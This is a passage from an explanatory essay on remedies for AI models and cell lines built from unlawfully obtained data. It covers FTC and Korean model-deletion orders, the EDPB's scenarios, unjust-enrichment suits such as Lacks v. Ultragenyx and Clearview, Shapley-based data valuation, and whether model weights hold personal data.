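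Little is publicly known about whether the companies complied. Cambridge Analytica had already collapsed in 2018, so the first order can hardly have affected it much. Everalbum had ninety days to delete its models, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Companies usually report on compliance to the agency rather than the public, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has deleted a model or just renamed it.

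### A more reluctant agency

The orders against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla became final in January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office. The agency's leadership and its attitude to AI companies have since changed. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026) reports that it did so because the case unduly burdened AI innovation. The Rytr order did not concern training data, but the next important case did.

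In 2014 the founder of Clarifai, a face recognition company, wrote to the dating site OkCupid that it must have a "HUGE amount of awesome data". OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The FTC alleged that OkCupid broke its own privacy policy by giving Clarifai nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other information, that it set no contractual limit on their use, and that it concealed this for years.

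The case ended on 30 March 2026 with a proposed settlement. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, and requires them to keep records and file reports. It has no clause on deleting photos or models, and the companies pay nothing. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the order imposes fewer duties than many of the agency's earlier privacy orders. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that commissioner Mark Meador that day described deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but said all options remained on the table.

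Clarifai deleted the photos anyway and certified this to the FTC on 7 April, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). On 16 April it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The company did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. If it used the models for most of the eleven or more years since it got the photos, deletion came too late to take away much of the gain.

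The FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026, after a breach exposed the details of 10.1 million students, it ordered an education company to delete records it did not need (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026). Ordering a company to delete a model is a larger step, and the FTC seems unlikely to take it often under its present leadership.

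### South Korea and the Kakao Pay scores

In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model trained on unlawfully obtained data. Apple had hired Alipay to help process App Store payments, and Alipay built the model to score each customer on whether they would have enough money to cover their purchases. The data came from Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app. PIPC (2025) found that in 2018 Kakao Pay sent Alipay information on some 16 million users to build the model, including their balances and numbers of recent payments. It later sent data on about 40 million users every day until May 2024. Kakao Pay had not obtained proper consent, and it included Android users, who had no App Store payments to score.

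The regulator fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won ($4.16 million), or about ten US cents per user, and Apple 2.4 billion won. It ordered Alipay to destroy the model, "to address the root cause" of the violations, but did not fine it. If Alipay had deleted only the data, it could have kept using the model trained on them.

Kakao Pay sued to overturn the sanctions against it and lost in June 2026. According to Sung (2026), in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*, the Seoul Administrative Court reasoned that users who agreed to identity checks and billing had not thereby agreed to be scored. Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reports that the company was considering an appeal. The ruling supports the finding behind the order against Alipay, but the court did not decide whether destroying a model is a fair remedy.

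It is also unclear whether the model has been deleted, because the regulator's compliance figure includes plans as well as completed actions. According to Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025), the regulator announced in December 2025 that companies had carried out, or at least submitted plans to carry out, 103 of the 108 orders, recommendations and disclosure orders due in the first half of the year.

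### Three scenarios in Europe

European regulators have so far concentrated on the underlying data, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, but they may also order a model destroyed. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board considered when they should do so, after the Irish regulator asked what happens to a model that a company has built unlawfully.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says a regulator can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the data set that it used unlawfully. The opinion mentions erasing the whole data set, the model, or both only where erasing that part is impossible and the wider erasure is proportionate. Regulators may consider the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the volume of personal data, whether the measure is technically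 and financially feasible, and whether the developer could put things right another way, such as by retraining.

The board then works through three scenarios. Suppose that a company trains a chatbot on patients' messages without any legal ground for using them.

In the first scenario, the chatbot retains patients' data and the same company still runs it. If a regulator orders the company to delete the data, the company may no longer use them in the chatbot either. Otherwise, the regulator decides case by case whether the company may keep using them. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the chatbot, the fact that it obtained the data unlawfully counts in the balancing test, partly because patients may not have expected their data to be used this way.

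In the second scenario the chatbot retains the data, but a hospital takes over the chatbot. The regulator should ask whether the hospital checked where the data came from and whether any regulator or court had found a breach. The riskier the chatbot is for the patients, the more thorough the check should be. A hospital that checked carefully can cite this in its defence, so the approach is gentler than the law of conversion. The judges in John Moore's case feared that conversion would make innocent researchers liable for cells they had no reason to suspect.

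In the third scenario, the company makes the chatbot anonymous before anyone uses it. The board considers a chatbot anonymous only if the chance of extracting a patient's data from it is insignificant. If the company can demonstrate this, the GDPR does not apply to running the chatbot, and the unlawful training should not affect its use. Regulators can still act against the original training.

Europe and the FTC differ most in the third scenario. Under the FTC's wording it matters where a model came from, while under the board's opinion it matters mainly what personal data the model still contains. So a European developer could take data unlawfully, make the model anonymous and keep the benefit, minus any fine. That makes sense in a law that protects personal data, but it leaves fines as the main deterrent.

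### How much should the developer lose?

In *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), the law professor Tiffany Li welcomed the FTC's remedy and pointed out the limits of deleting only the data. Wilf-Townsend quotes her as supporting a right to model deletion in privacy law, because the greater risk would make companies more careful.

Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this and thinks the FTC's own cases were plausibly reasonable. He objects to the words "in whole or in part", which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Under this rule, a company must destroy its model however small the unlawful share of the data, whether or not that share improved the model and whether or not the company knew about it. Ordinary disgorgement takes only the gain that the wrong caused. He also expects trouble from private lawsuits, where a claim that would otherwise settle cheaply could put a company's most valuable asset at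 risk.

A rough calculation partly supports him. He cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train. Suppose a developer spent that much on a model and obtained 0.1 per cent of the training data unlawfully. On the crude assumption that all the data contributed equally, the unlawful part accounts for $78,000 of the model's value. Destroying the model would cost the developer the full $78 million, a thousand times as much.

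But a penalty equal to the gain is too small to deter anyone, because regulators do not catch every offender. If p is the chance of being caught, D the penalty and G the gain, breaking the law pays unless

p × D > G

With a one in ten chance of being caught, D must be more than ten times G, or $780,000 in this example. Deterrence therefore justifies taking more than the gain, but far less than the whole model. If a second developer obtained all its data unlawfully, its gain would be $78 million and its expected loss from destruction only $7.8 million. Destroying the model is far too harsh on the first developer but too lenient on the second, who needs a fine as well. This is a particular problem in the United States, where the FTC had no power to fine OkCupid for the violations it alleged.

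Destruction can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. In a conversation recorded for the website Lawfare, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, an article by Christina Lee, a law scholar at George Washington University. Lee points out that if many companies build on one model and its maker has to delete it, their products may stop working, while the maker may lose little. She also separates orders that punish unlawful collection from orders that stop a harmful use, which work more like a product recall. The distinction matters in Rite Aid's case because the company misused a face recognition system it had obtained from another firm, but the order was aimed at models derived from its shoppers' images, which may not include the one that misidentified them.

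Wilf-Townsend would have courts ask how culpable the developer was, who would be harmed by deleting the model or by leaving it in use, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. The European board asks similar questions. On the regulator's findings, the answers all favor deleting Alipay's model, which was built on data sent without consent and served one narrow purpose. A hospital's sepsis predictor trained on a million records, a few hundred of them unlawfully obtained, is a much better candidate for retraining without those records, because destroying it at once could harm newborns whose parents had no part in the breach.

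The Texas parents offered the state a narrower remedy of this kind, under which it could keep the samples of families who agreed and destroy the rest. This was possible because the cards were still in storage. An AI developer can do the equivalent only if it still has its training data and can tell which records it should not have used.

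## The view that people should share in the proceeds

When a regulator has a model destroyed, the developer loses its gain, but the people whose data trained the model receive nothing. Many of them might prefer that the model stay in use and the developer pay them. AI developers already pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and drug companies that work with cell lines pay for equipment and staff. The user or patient who supplied the data or tissue is often the only contributor who isn't paid.

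A claim to payment can succeed where a claim to ownership has failed. John Moore's conversion claim failed because he could not show that he still owned his cells. A claim for unjust enrichment does not require ownership, because the judge asks whether it is fair to keep the gain. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law American courts often follow, has published two relevant examples. In one, a doctor notices that a patient's blood is unusually valuable and secretly sells the leftover samples to researchers for $25,000. The doctor drew no more blood than the treatment required, and local law does not let the patient sue for conversion, but the patient can still recover the $25,000. In the other, a pharmacy sells its customers' data to a national chain in violation of their privacy rights, and the customers can recover the resulting gain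 from either business. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland relied on both examples in *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc.* (2024), a ruling on HeLa cells.

The pharmacy's customers closely resemble people whose data a developer bought for training. But the customers win because the pharmacy violated their rights, and someone whose public restaurant review ends up in a training set may not be able to identify any right that the developer violated.

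### The Canavan families

Canavan disease is an inherited disorder that destroys the brain's white matter, and most children who have it die young. In 1987 Daniel Greenberg, who had two children with the disease, asked the researcher Reuben Matalon to look for the gene. Greenberg and other families gave him money, blood, urine and tissue from autopsies, and helped him find more affected families. Matalon moved to Miami Children's Hospital and found the gene in 1993. The hospital obtained a patent in 1997, then charged royalties on genetic tests and limited which laboratories could offer them. The families sued because they had expected a cheap test that anyone could get.

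In *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute* (2003), a federal judge in Florida dismissed five of the families' six claims. The conversion claim failed because the families had given the samples voluntarily, and the judge thought a continuing right over the results would cripple medical research. He also refused to make researchers disclose their financial interests to donors, although California's court had required this of Moore's doctor.

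The judge let the claim for unjust enrichment go ahead. Under the test he applied, as Col sets it out, the plaintiff must have given the defendant a benefit that the defendant knew about, the defendant must have accepted and kept it, and keeping it without paying must be unfair. The judge was persuaded because the families had been collaborators who put time and substantial resources into the search. The case settled later that year. The hospital could go on charging for clinical tests but had to let researchers use the gene without a licence, and no court decided whether it owed the families money.

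The reasoning helps few people other than families who do what Greenberg did. A forum user whose posts a developer scraped did not write them to help build a model. The same facts would also not produce the same gain today because, as Col points out, the Supreme Court's *Myriad* ruling has made patents on naturally occurring genes invalid.

Another patient group avoided the problem by bargaining first. Sharon and Patrick Terry, whose two children have a disease called PXE that damages the skin and eyes, set up their own collection of blood and tissue in the 1990s and gave access only to researchers who agreed to share any rights in the results. The patent on the PXE gene, granted in 2004, named Sharon Terry as a co-inventor. The Terrys could set terms because they controlled samples that researchers could not easily get elsewhere. A single patient with a common illness or a single user of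 a website has no such advantage.

### Henrietta Lacks and her estate

Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore diagnosed Henrietta Lacks with cervical cancer in January 1951. She was a Black mother of five, aged about thirty, and the hospital treated her in a segregated ward. On 5 February, while she was under anaesthetic for radium treatment, a surgeon cut two small pieces of tissue from her cervix and passed them to George Gey. She died on 4 October, and her family buried her in an unmarked grave. Gey told people the cells had come from a woman called Helen Lane. The public learned the story mainly from Rebecca Skloot's 2010 book, which also described relatives with chronic illnesses and no health insurance.

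Accounts differ on why the surgeon took Henrietta Lacks's tissue. Witte (2026), in *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks' estate over use of her cancer cells*, describes the sample as part of a biopsy. The estate says the surgeon took it purely for research, not for her treatment. If the estate is right, the surgeon committed battery, the civil wrong of touching someone without consent. Moore had no such claim for his spleen, because he had agreed to the operation and needed it.

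Henrietta Lacks's estate has sued four companies over HeLa cells for unjust enrichment. It sued Thermo Fisher on 4 October 2021, seventy years to the day after she died. Witte covers the first two settlements, and *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman's Cells in Drug Research* (Brittain, 2026) covers the latest one.

| Company | Sued | What the estate alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
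| Thermo Fisher | 2021 | Went on selling HeLa products long after their origin was well known | Settled in 2023 |
| Ultragenyx | 2023 | Uses HeLa cells to make gene therapies | Still in court in March 2026 |
| Novartis | 2024 | Profited from commercialising the cell line | Settled in February 2026 |
| Viatris | 2024 | Used the cells to test a herpes drug and an antidepressant | Settled in March 2026 |

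The terms of all three settlements are secret, so another patient's lawyer cannot use the sums as a guide to price. The settlements also set no precedent, because a settlement binds only the people who sign it and no judge decides who was right. The companies may have feared losing, or they may have wanted to end years of legal bills and bad publicity about a famous injustice. The legal theory therefore depends mostly on the case that has not settled.

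### Why the Ultragenyx claim went ahead

Ultragenyx develops gene therapies, which use harmless viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. It grows the viruses in HeLa cells and licensed the technology to another drug company in a deal worth $200 million. But it had no product on the market that relied on HeLa when the estate sued, according to Pink Sheet's *Ultragenyx Faces Henrietta Lacks Suit Modeled On Action Against Thermo Fisher*.

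In May 2024, Judge Deborah Boardman refused the company's request to dismiss the case. As in Moore's case, there had been no trial, so she assumed the estate's allegations were true.

Maryland's test for unjust enrichment is the one the Florida judge applied to the Canavan families. The benefit here was the cells. Boardman said she did not need to decide whether Lacks still owned them after they left her body, because it was enough that the cell line began with her and that the company now had some of it. The company obviously knew it had the cells. The test did not require the company to know how Gey got them, though that knowledge could affect fairness.

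Boardman found three possible grounds for unfairness. The surgeon's act resembled taking someone else's property, broke the duty that doctors owe their patients, and was battery. The last two do not depend on the patient owning the cells. The doctors, not Ultragenyx, committed these wrongs, but a company can be liable for keeping what someone else wrongly took.

Ultragenyx argued, among other things, that it might have bought the cells in good faith and for a fair price, which is normally a complete defence. Boardman replied that the company would have to prove this later, and that the estate had alleged that the company knew the cells' history and never paid real value for them. The company's website had said that the hospital collected Lacks's tissue without her knowledge.

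The defendant also argued that a drug company in 2023 was too remote from an operation in 1951. Boardman held that remoteness limits how much a defendant must pay but does not affect whether it is liable. She quoted an example in which a landowner opens a cave to tourists, although 30 per cent of it lies under his neighbour's land. He owes the neighbour 30 per cent of the profits from the cave, but nothing from the hotel he built nearby for the visitors. By the same reasoning, a hospital chain that owed patients something for a diagnostic model would probably not owe them a share of its car park income.

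Ultragenyx came closest to succeeding with the defence that the estate had sued too late. Maryland allows three years for such claims, and HeLa had been in commercial use for decades. But the state denies this defence to out-of-state companies that do business there without registering, and Ultragenyx had not registered. A registered company would be in a much better position, so the estate's progress is weaker evidence than it seems that claims over other old samples could succeed. Ultragenyx then challenged the registration rule as unconstitutional, according to Law360's *Henrietta Lacks Family Still Seeks Justice For Immortal Cells* (2024). In March 2025, the judge refused to decide the case for the company at that stage or to let it appeal early (Boardman, 2025, *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc*). A year later the suit was still going, and no court had ruled that any company owed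 the estate money.

The amount the estate would receive if it wins is very uncertain. It wants the company's net profits from HeLa, a ban on further use without the estate's permission, and rights over the cells and related patents. Boardman held that the profits were not a separate benefit from Lacks, though they might help to show what the cells were worth. The cells could be valued at the price of a vial or at some fraction of a $200 million licensing deal.

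The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2023) argued in a brief in the case that the enrichment is unjust partly because it came from a long history of medical experiments on Black and poor patients, and that each profitable use of the cells without the estate's consent injures the family again. This is a good reason to treat the Lacks family's claim as special, but a weaker reason to pay everyone whose tissue or data somebody used. A ruling based on it would not settle what a company owes a patient who was neither singled out nor operated on without permission.

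The majority in Moore's case feared that patients' claims would slow research, and Bioethics Today raises the same worry about lawsuits over any cell line with a traceable source. The risk of lawsuits also gives AI developers an incentive to delete names from their data so that its sources can't be traced. Deleting names protects people's privacy but makes it harder for them to claim payment.

### A share in Clearview

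Clearview AI runs a search engine for faces. It copied billions of photographs from websites and social media, and its software turned each face into measurements that a computer can compare. A customer uploads a photo of a stranger and gets back other photos of the same person, with links that may reveal a name, friends, or political and religious ties. After the New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, people across the United States sued it, and the courts combined the cases in Illinois.

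The plaintiffs' claims were very unequal. Illinois's biometric privacy law covers data such as fingerprints and face measurements, and lets people claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. Residents of California, New York and Virginia relied on state laws that were less suited to the case. Everyone else could claim little beyond unjust enrichment.

Clearview could not have paid a large judgment, so the first settlement talks failed. The second round produced an unusual deal in which the people in the database would get the value of a 23 per cent stake in the company if it went public or was sold. Otherwise a court-appointed official could sell the stake, or demand 17 per cent of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval, as long as he did so by the end of September 2027. The stake was worth about $51.75 million, based on a January 2024 valuation of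 $225 million.

None of the eight original class representatives would agree to the Clearview settlement, and the lawyers running the case replaced them all. Those lawyers said that some of the representatives' attorneys wanted a ban on Clearview's conduct instead of money, and that others were ready to bankrupt the company. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected, according to Wainer's *Take It at Face Value*, but a federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025.

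Two class members appealed with the help of the consumer group Public Citizen, and on 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit set the approval aside because of how the deal divided the money. Each Illinois resident would have had ten shares, each resident of the other three states five, and everybody else one. Every representative who supported the deal came from one of the favoured states. Hamilton (2026) wrote for the court in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* that the ratios might well be fair, but that nobody could tell, because the people with one share had no representative of their own when the lawyers set the ratios.

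Some invented numbers show what was at stake for each person. Suppose that the class has 200 million members, of whom 8 million live in Illinois and 50 million in the other three states. The number of shares is then

(8 million × 10) + (50 million × 5) + (142 million × 1) = 472 million

and each share of the $51.75 million is worth about 11 cents. An Illinois resident would get $1.10, a Californian 55 cents and a Texan 11 cents, before lawyers' fees. In practice most people never file a claim, so those who did would get more. But somebody with a legal claim for at least $1,000 would still be giving it up for very little.

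The objectors mainly opposed the stake itself. Public Citizen says on its case page, *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*, that the deal made class members endorse the activity they were suing over. The class members' payment would depend on Clearview growing, and it grows by searching more faces for more customers. The objectors' lawyers quoted an article by Margaret Schaack, who described such deals as "transforming victims into shareholders".

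Hamilton found nothing inherently wrong with the stake. Any payment in shares is uncertain, and the likely alternative was that Clearview would go bankrupt and pay nobody. The objectors also had not named a law that Clearview's current business clearly breaks. The company now sells only to government agencies and their contractors, and it is for legislators to decide whether that should continue. A footnote mentions Schaack's idea of letting uneasy class members sell their shares to others, though the buyers would then profit from the same searches.

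The objection is strong against Clearview, because people complained about the product itself. It is much weaker against a hospital's sepsis predictor, since most parents would be glad to see it succeed even if they resented not being asked. The objection also applies to any royalty, including the share of profits that the Lacks estate wants. A fixed payment avoids the problem, but only a company with money can make one. The Clearview case has gone back to the trial court, where the judge must look more closely at the company's finances if the parties make a similar deal.

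The stake let the parties bargain over the total without working out what any face was worth. The split of ten, five and one followed the strength of each group's legal claims, even though a photograph from Illinois is no more useful for face recognition than one from Ohio.

### Col's quasi-property right

Col proposes giving people a new right to payment for their health data. She calls it quasi-property, a term for rights held only against certain people and only after a certain event. The idea of quasi-property goes back to a 1918 case in which the US Supreme Court stopped one news agency from selling a rival's fresh reports as its own but left readers free to repeat the news.

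Under her proposal, a person could sue a business that used their health data if:

- the use earned money above some threshold;
- what the business sold was substantially similar to the person's data;
- the data were substantial, unique or useful;
- the business had not paid the person fairly.

Under the right she proposes, the person could get money but could not stop the use, and would get nothing from a project that had no earnings, even if it had great social value. This right is closer to Jorge Contreras's liability rules than to ownership. She prefers it to a claim for unjust enrichment, which she thinks requires the user to have gained at the person's expense.

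In her worked example, a hospital collects a patient's raw information, processes it and sells it to a data science firm. The firm refines it and sells it to a software firm, which trains a model for precision medicine (treatment fitted to the individual patient). All three earn money. Because the patient can trace the sales, she can sue any of them, and the court checks whether their combined earnings pass the threshold. If the hospital earned very little compared with the software firm, the patient could sue it only together with the software firm.

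Suppose the hospital sold the data for $1 million, the data firm resold them for $5 million, and the model earned $50 million (these figures are invented). The combined earnings are $56 million, though the model's customers paid only $50 million. Adding up earnings at every step makes the threshold easier to pass each time a record is resold, whether or not anyone makes a larger profit.

The example also assumes that the answers the model learns to predict all come from one patient, which is rarely true of real models. Col makes this assumption deliberately, to put the patient in the same position as Moore and Lacks. But a model that predicts who will respond to a drug must be trained on data from both patients who responded and patients who did not. With thousands of patients, no single record looks substantially similar to the weights, and the test she borrowed from copyright and design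 patents stops working. She concedes that having many plaintiffs could weaken the case for the right.

Proof is another difficulty, because Col's patient has to show that the data were hers, and Col assumes that the product still contains something that identifies her. A developer that strips names early, as privacy law encourages, would usually defeat the claim. The right therefore works best for the few patients with very rare conditions whose records a company bought under their names. Everybody else needs some other way to show that their data mattered.

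### What one person's data are worth

The obvious way to measure a person's contribution is to train the model without them and see how much worse it gets. Researchers call the difference the leave-one-out value. If v(S) is the score of a model trained on a set of sources S, and N is the set of all sources, then for source i

leave-one-out value = v(N) − v(N without i)

Suppose a model learns from data from three clinics, A, B and C, and is scored by the percentage of test cases it gets right. A and B treat the same kinds of patients, and C treats a different kind.

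| Data used | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| A, B, or A and B | 70 |
| C | 60 |
| C with A, with B, or with both | 80 |

If A leaves, the score stays at 80, because the model learns the same things from B's data. A's leave-one-out value is therefore 0, and so is B's. C's is 80 − 70 = 10. But if A and B both leave, the score falls to 60. Together the two clinics account for 20 points, but a developer that paid by leave-one-out value would pay them nothing.

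The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation, accounts for this overlap. Each source's credit is the improvement from adding it to the sources before it, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
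| B, A, C | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The three values add up to 30, which is exactly how far the data raised the score. For n sources, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of sources in it. It is the only rule that always shares out the whole gain, treats interchangeable sources alike, gives nothing to a source that never helps, and adds up consistently across different tests.

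It can be cheated. If A registers a copy of its records under another name, three interchangeable sources split the 20 points equally. A then gets 13.3 points through its two names, and B's share falls from 10 to 6.7.

Both measures also give the sources all 30 points, as if the developer had contributed nothing, and no court would accept that. The same arithmetic can include the developer as a fourth party without whom there is no gain at all. The developer then gets 18.3 points, C gets 5, and A and B get 3.3 each. The more the sources overlap, the worse they do. If any one of n interchangeable sources would be enough, the developer's share of the gain is

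n / (n + 1)

With a thousand such sources, the developer gets 99.9 per cent of the proceeds. If the thousand negotiate and can refuse as one body, they get half under the same rule. This is probably the best argument for collective payment, because it does not depend on anyone's data being special. It does assume that the developer cannot get data elsewhere, and if patients in one country bargain as a group, the developer may buy records in another.

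### Measuring contributions in large models

The exact Shapley calculation needs the scores of eight training sets for three sources, counting the empty set, and more than a billion for thirty. Even one leave-one-out test of a chatbot means paying to train it again. The result might be meaningless, because two models trained on identical data from different random starting points score slightly differently, and one person's data usually has a smaller effect than that.

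Researchers therefore estimate the values without retraining. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025), Jiachen Wang and colleagues compute each example's share of the improvement at every step of training and add up the shares as they go, which takes little extra computation. This credits the data for its contribution to the specific model the developer trained, as a payment scheme should. But they tested the method on language models far smaller than those behind current chatbots, and it requires access to the training run, so outsiders cannot check the result.

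In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Tyler Chang and colleagues traced the answers of a model with 8 billion weights back to a training text of about 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The passages that most influenced a factual answer were often not the ones that stated the fact, which an ordinary text search was better at finding. A scheme that paid people for their text's influence would therefore often pay different people from one that paid them for being the source of a fact.

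Accuracy is also a problem. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom report in *MAGIC* (2025) that earlier methods for large models often predict poorly what happens when developers remove the data. Their own method is much more accurate, but it requires the developer to control and repeat the training exactly, and they tested it on much smaller jobs than training a leading chatbot from scratch.

These methods could support payments to large sources, such as a hospital, a newspaper archive or a website with millions of posts, where the effect is large enough to distinguish from noise. They cannot yet put a reliable price on one person's messages. They also do not convert a score into money, since a ten-point gain might be worth millions in a cancer test and almost nothing in a program that suggests film titles.

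### Two dollars each, or a fund

Even a perfect measure would leave most people with very small payments. As a hypothetical case, suppose that a developer makes $10 billion in profit and gives a tenth of it to the 500 million people whose data it used:

$10 billion × 0.1 ÷ 500 million = $2 each

Handing over the entire profit would raise each person's payment to only $20. If it costs 50 cents to check a person's identity and send the money, that uses up a quarter of the $2 payment. The company would also have to collect names and bank details for people it had no other reason to identify, which is a poor result for anyone worried about privacy.

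Payments can be much larger when there are fewer claimants with clearer rights. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. These claimants had identifiable works and could seek heavy damages under copyright law, unlike most people whose personal data went into a model.

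For everyone else, a common fund makes better use of the money. The same $1 billion could pay for clinics, or for research on diseases that companies neglect. In 2000 the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international body of geneticists, similarly recommended that companies profiting from genetic research give perhaps 1 to 3 per cent of their net profit to health care or humanitarian work. On an annual net profit of $10 billion, that is $100 million to $300 million. A fund can also be run without tracing whose record changed which weight, and it suits data that are valuable only in bulk.

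Sharing the proceeds can reach people whom the courts have not helped. In 2020 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, gave a six-figure sum to the Henrietta Lacks Foundation, which makes grants to her descendants and to others whose bodies researchers used without consent. But the money was a gift, so the institute chose the amount and nobody could have sued for more.

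Individual payment makes more sense than a fund for people whose contribution can be measured, such as an artist whom users imitate by name or a patient like Lacks. They should not have to share the payment with half a billion strangers. Somebody also has to run a fund, and the Clearview appeal shows how quickly that leads to a dispute. The people in a training set live in many countries and have never met, so whoever negotiates for them will need authority to do so, probably from a legislature. If a developer picks the trustees itself, its payments are donations that it can stop at any time.

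## Whether a trained model still contains personal data

A developer can pay into a fund without finding out what its model has retained about anyone, but it has to find out to answer a request for erasure. The GDPR's duty to erase applies to the model only if the weights hold personal data. In 2023 and 2024, before researchers had made most of the best measurements of what models retain, European regulators gave conflicting answers on whether weights hold personal data.

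### Fragments of names

In July 2024 the data protection authority of Hamburg published a discussion paper arguing that large language models store no personal data. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, a commentary by Francis, Do and Gray for the Future of Privacy Forum, summarises its reasoning. Before training, software splits text into fragments called tokens, so a surname may become two or three tokens, and converts them into numbers. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reflect how tokens tend to go together across the whole collection. The authority thought that this process removes the link to a particular person and leaves only general patterns. It concluded that people can demand access or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not for the model itself, and that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

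The Danish regulator had assumed much the same in its 2023 guidance for public bodies. It accepted that an attacker can sometimes identify people from a model, but would treat that as a data breach rather than as evidence that the model is personal data.

The argument that a model contains no personal data because it stores only numerical fragments is weak. Every computer file stores names as numbers, and a compressed file does not keep them letter by letter. If a model gives a private person's correct address to anyone who asks, and nobody could have guessed it, the address was in the weights in some form. The judges in John Moore's case also relied on a difference in form when they called the cell line distinct from his cells, though every cell in it carried his genome.

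Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards had argued the opposite of Hamburg's view six years earlier, in *Algorithms that Remember* (2018). They drew on experiments in which someone with access to a model and a few facts about a person could work out further facts. In one, researchers used a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin to predict patients' genetic markers. With a patient's dose and basic details such as age, they could predict the markers better than from the basic details alone. Veale and his colleagues compared such a model to records with codes in place of names, which can still be personal data. They concluded that some models could therefore be personal data themselves, and that rights such as erasure might apply to them.

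But the warfarin experiment doesn't by itself show that a model contains its training patients' data. Genes affect how much warfarin a person needs, so a good model can be used to infer something about the genes of any patient whose dose is known, including patients who were never in the training set. Deleting one patient's record would not change that. It makes more sense to say a model contains a person's data if it reveals more about them than it would have without their record.

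### The European test

The EDPB rejected Hamburg's general answer in December 2024. It reasoned that information can stay "absorbed" in the weights, and can relate to a person even if only software can read it. The board thinks a model designed to give out personal data, such as a voice generator tuned to imitate one speaker, cannot be anonymous. Regulators must decide case by case for all other models.

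For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data used in training from its weights must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that such data would appear in its answers, whether or not the user was looking for them. Regulators should consider the means that the developer or anyone else might reasonably use, including the cost, time and technology available. A hospital that lets only its staff use a model may therefore need less testing than a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download. The board warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. If a developer cannot document its claim of anonymity, a regulator can find that it has breached its duty of accountability without settling what the weights contain.

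The test applies to "any data subject", so a developer cannot pass it by showing that the average person is safe.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that whether data is personal depends partly on who holds it. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, began when the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, said the agency should have told people about Deloitte. The Court agreed that the comments were personal data for the agency, which held the key to the codes, and that the agency's duty to inform people had to be judged from its own position, not Deloitte's. But the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had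 no reasonable means of finding out who wrote them. The Court was interpreting the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

The ruling matters most for models trained on records that had codes instead of names. For example, a hospital might train a sepsis predictor on coded records and sell it to a clinic abroad. Even if the weights retain traces of one baby's record, the clinic may be unable to tell whose it is, so the weights could be personal data for the hospital but not for the clinic. The ruling makes little difference for a chatbot trained on web pages, because if it names a person and states her illness, any reader can identify her. The Court also accepted that data can become personal again when they reach somebody who can identify the person, which could happen if the hospital's model were published and reached the baby's neighbours.

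David Rosenthal, a technology lawyer whose analysis Francis and colleagues describe, had already argued for judging a model from the position of its users and of those who see its output. In his view, a prompt that nobody would expect to produce information about a particular person involves no personal data, even if another prompt to the same model does. This rule is sensible for a user but less useful to a developer facing an erasure request, who has to consider everybody's prompts.

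### California's list

In September 2024, California amended its consumer privacy law through AB 1008 to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". An earlier draft named the weights of neural networks, but legislators removed those words.

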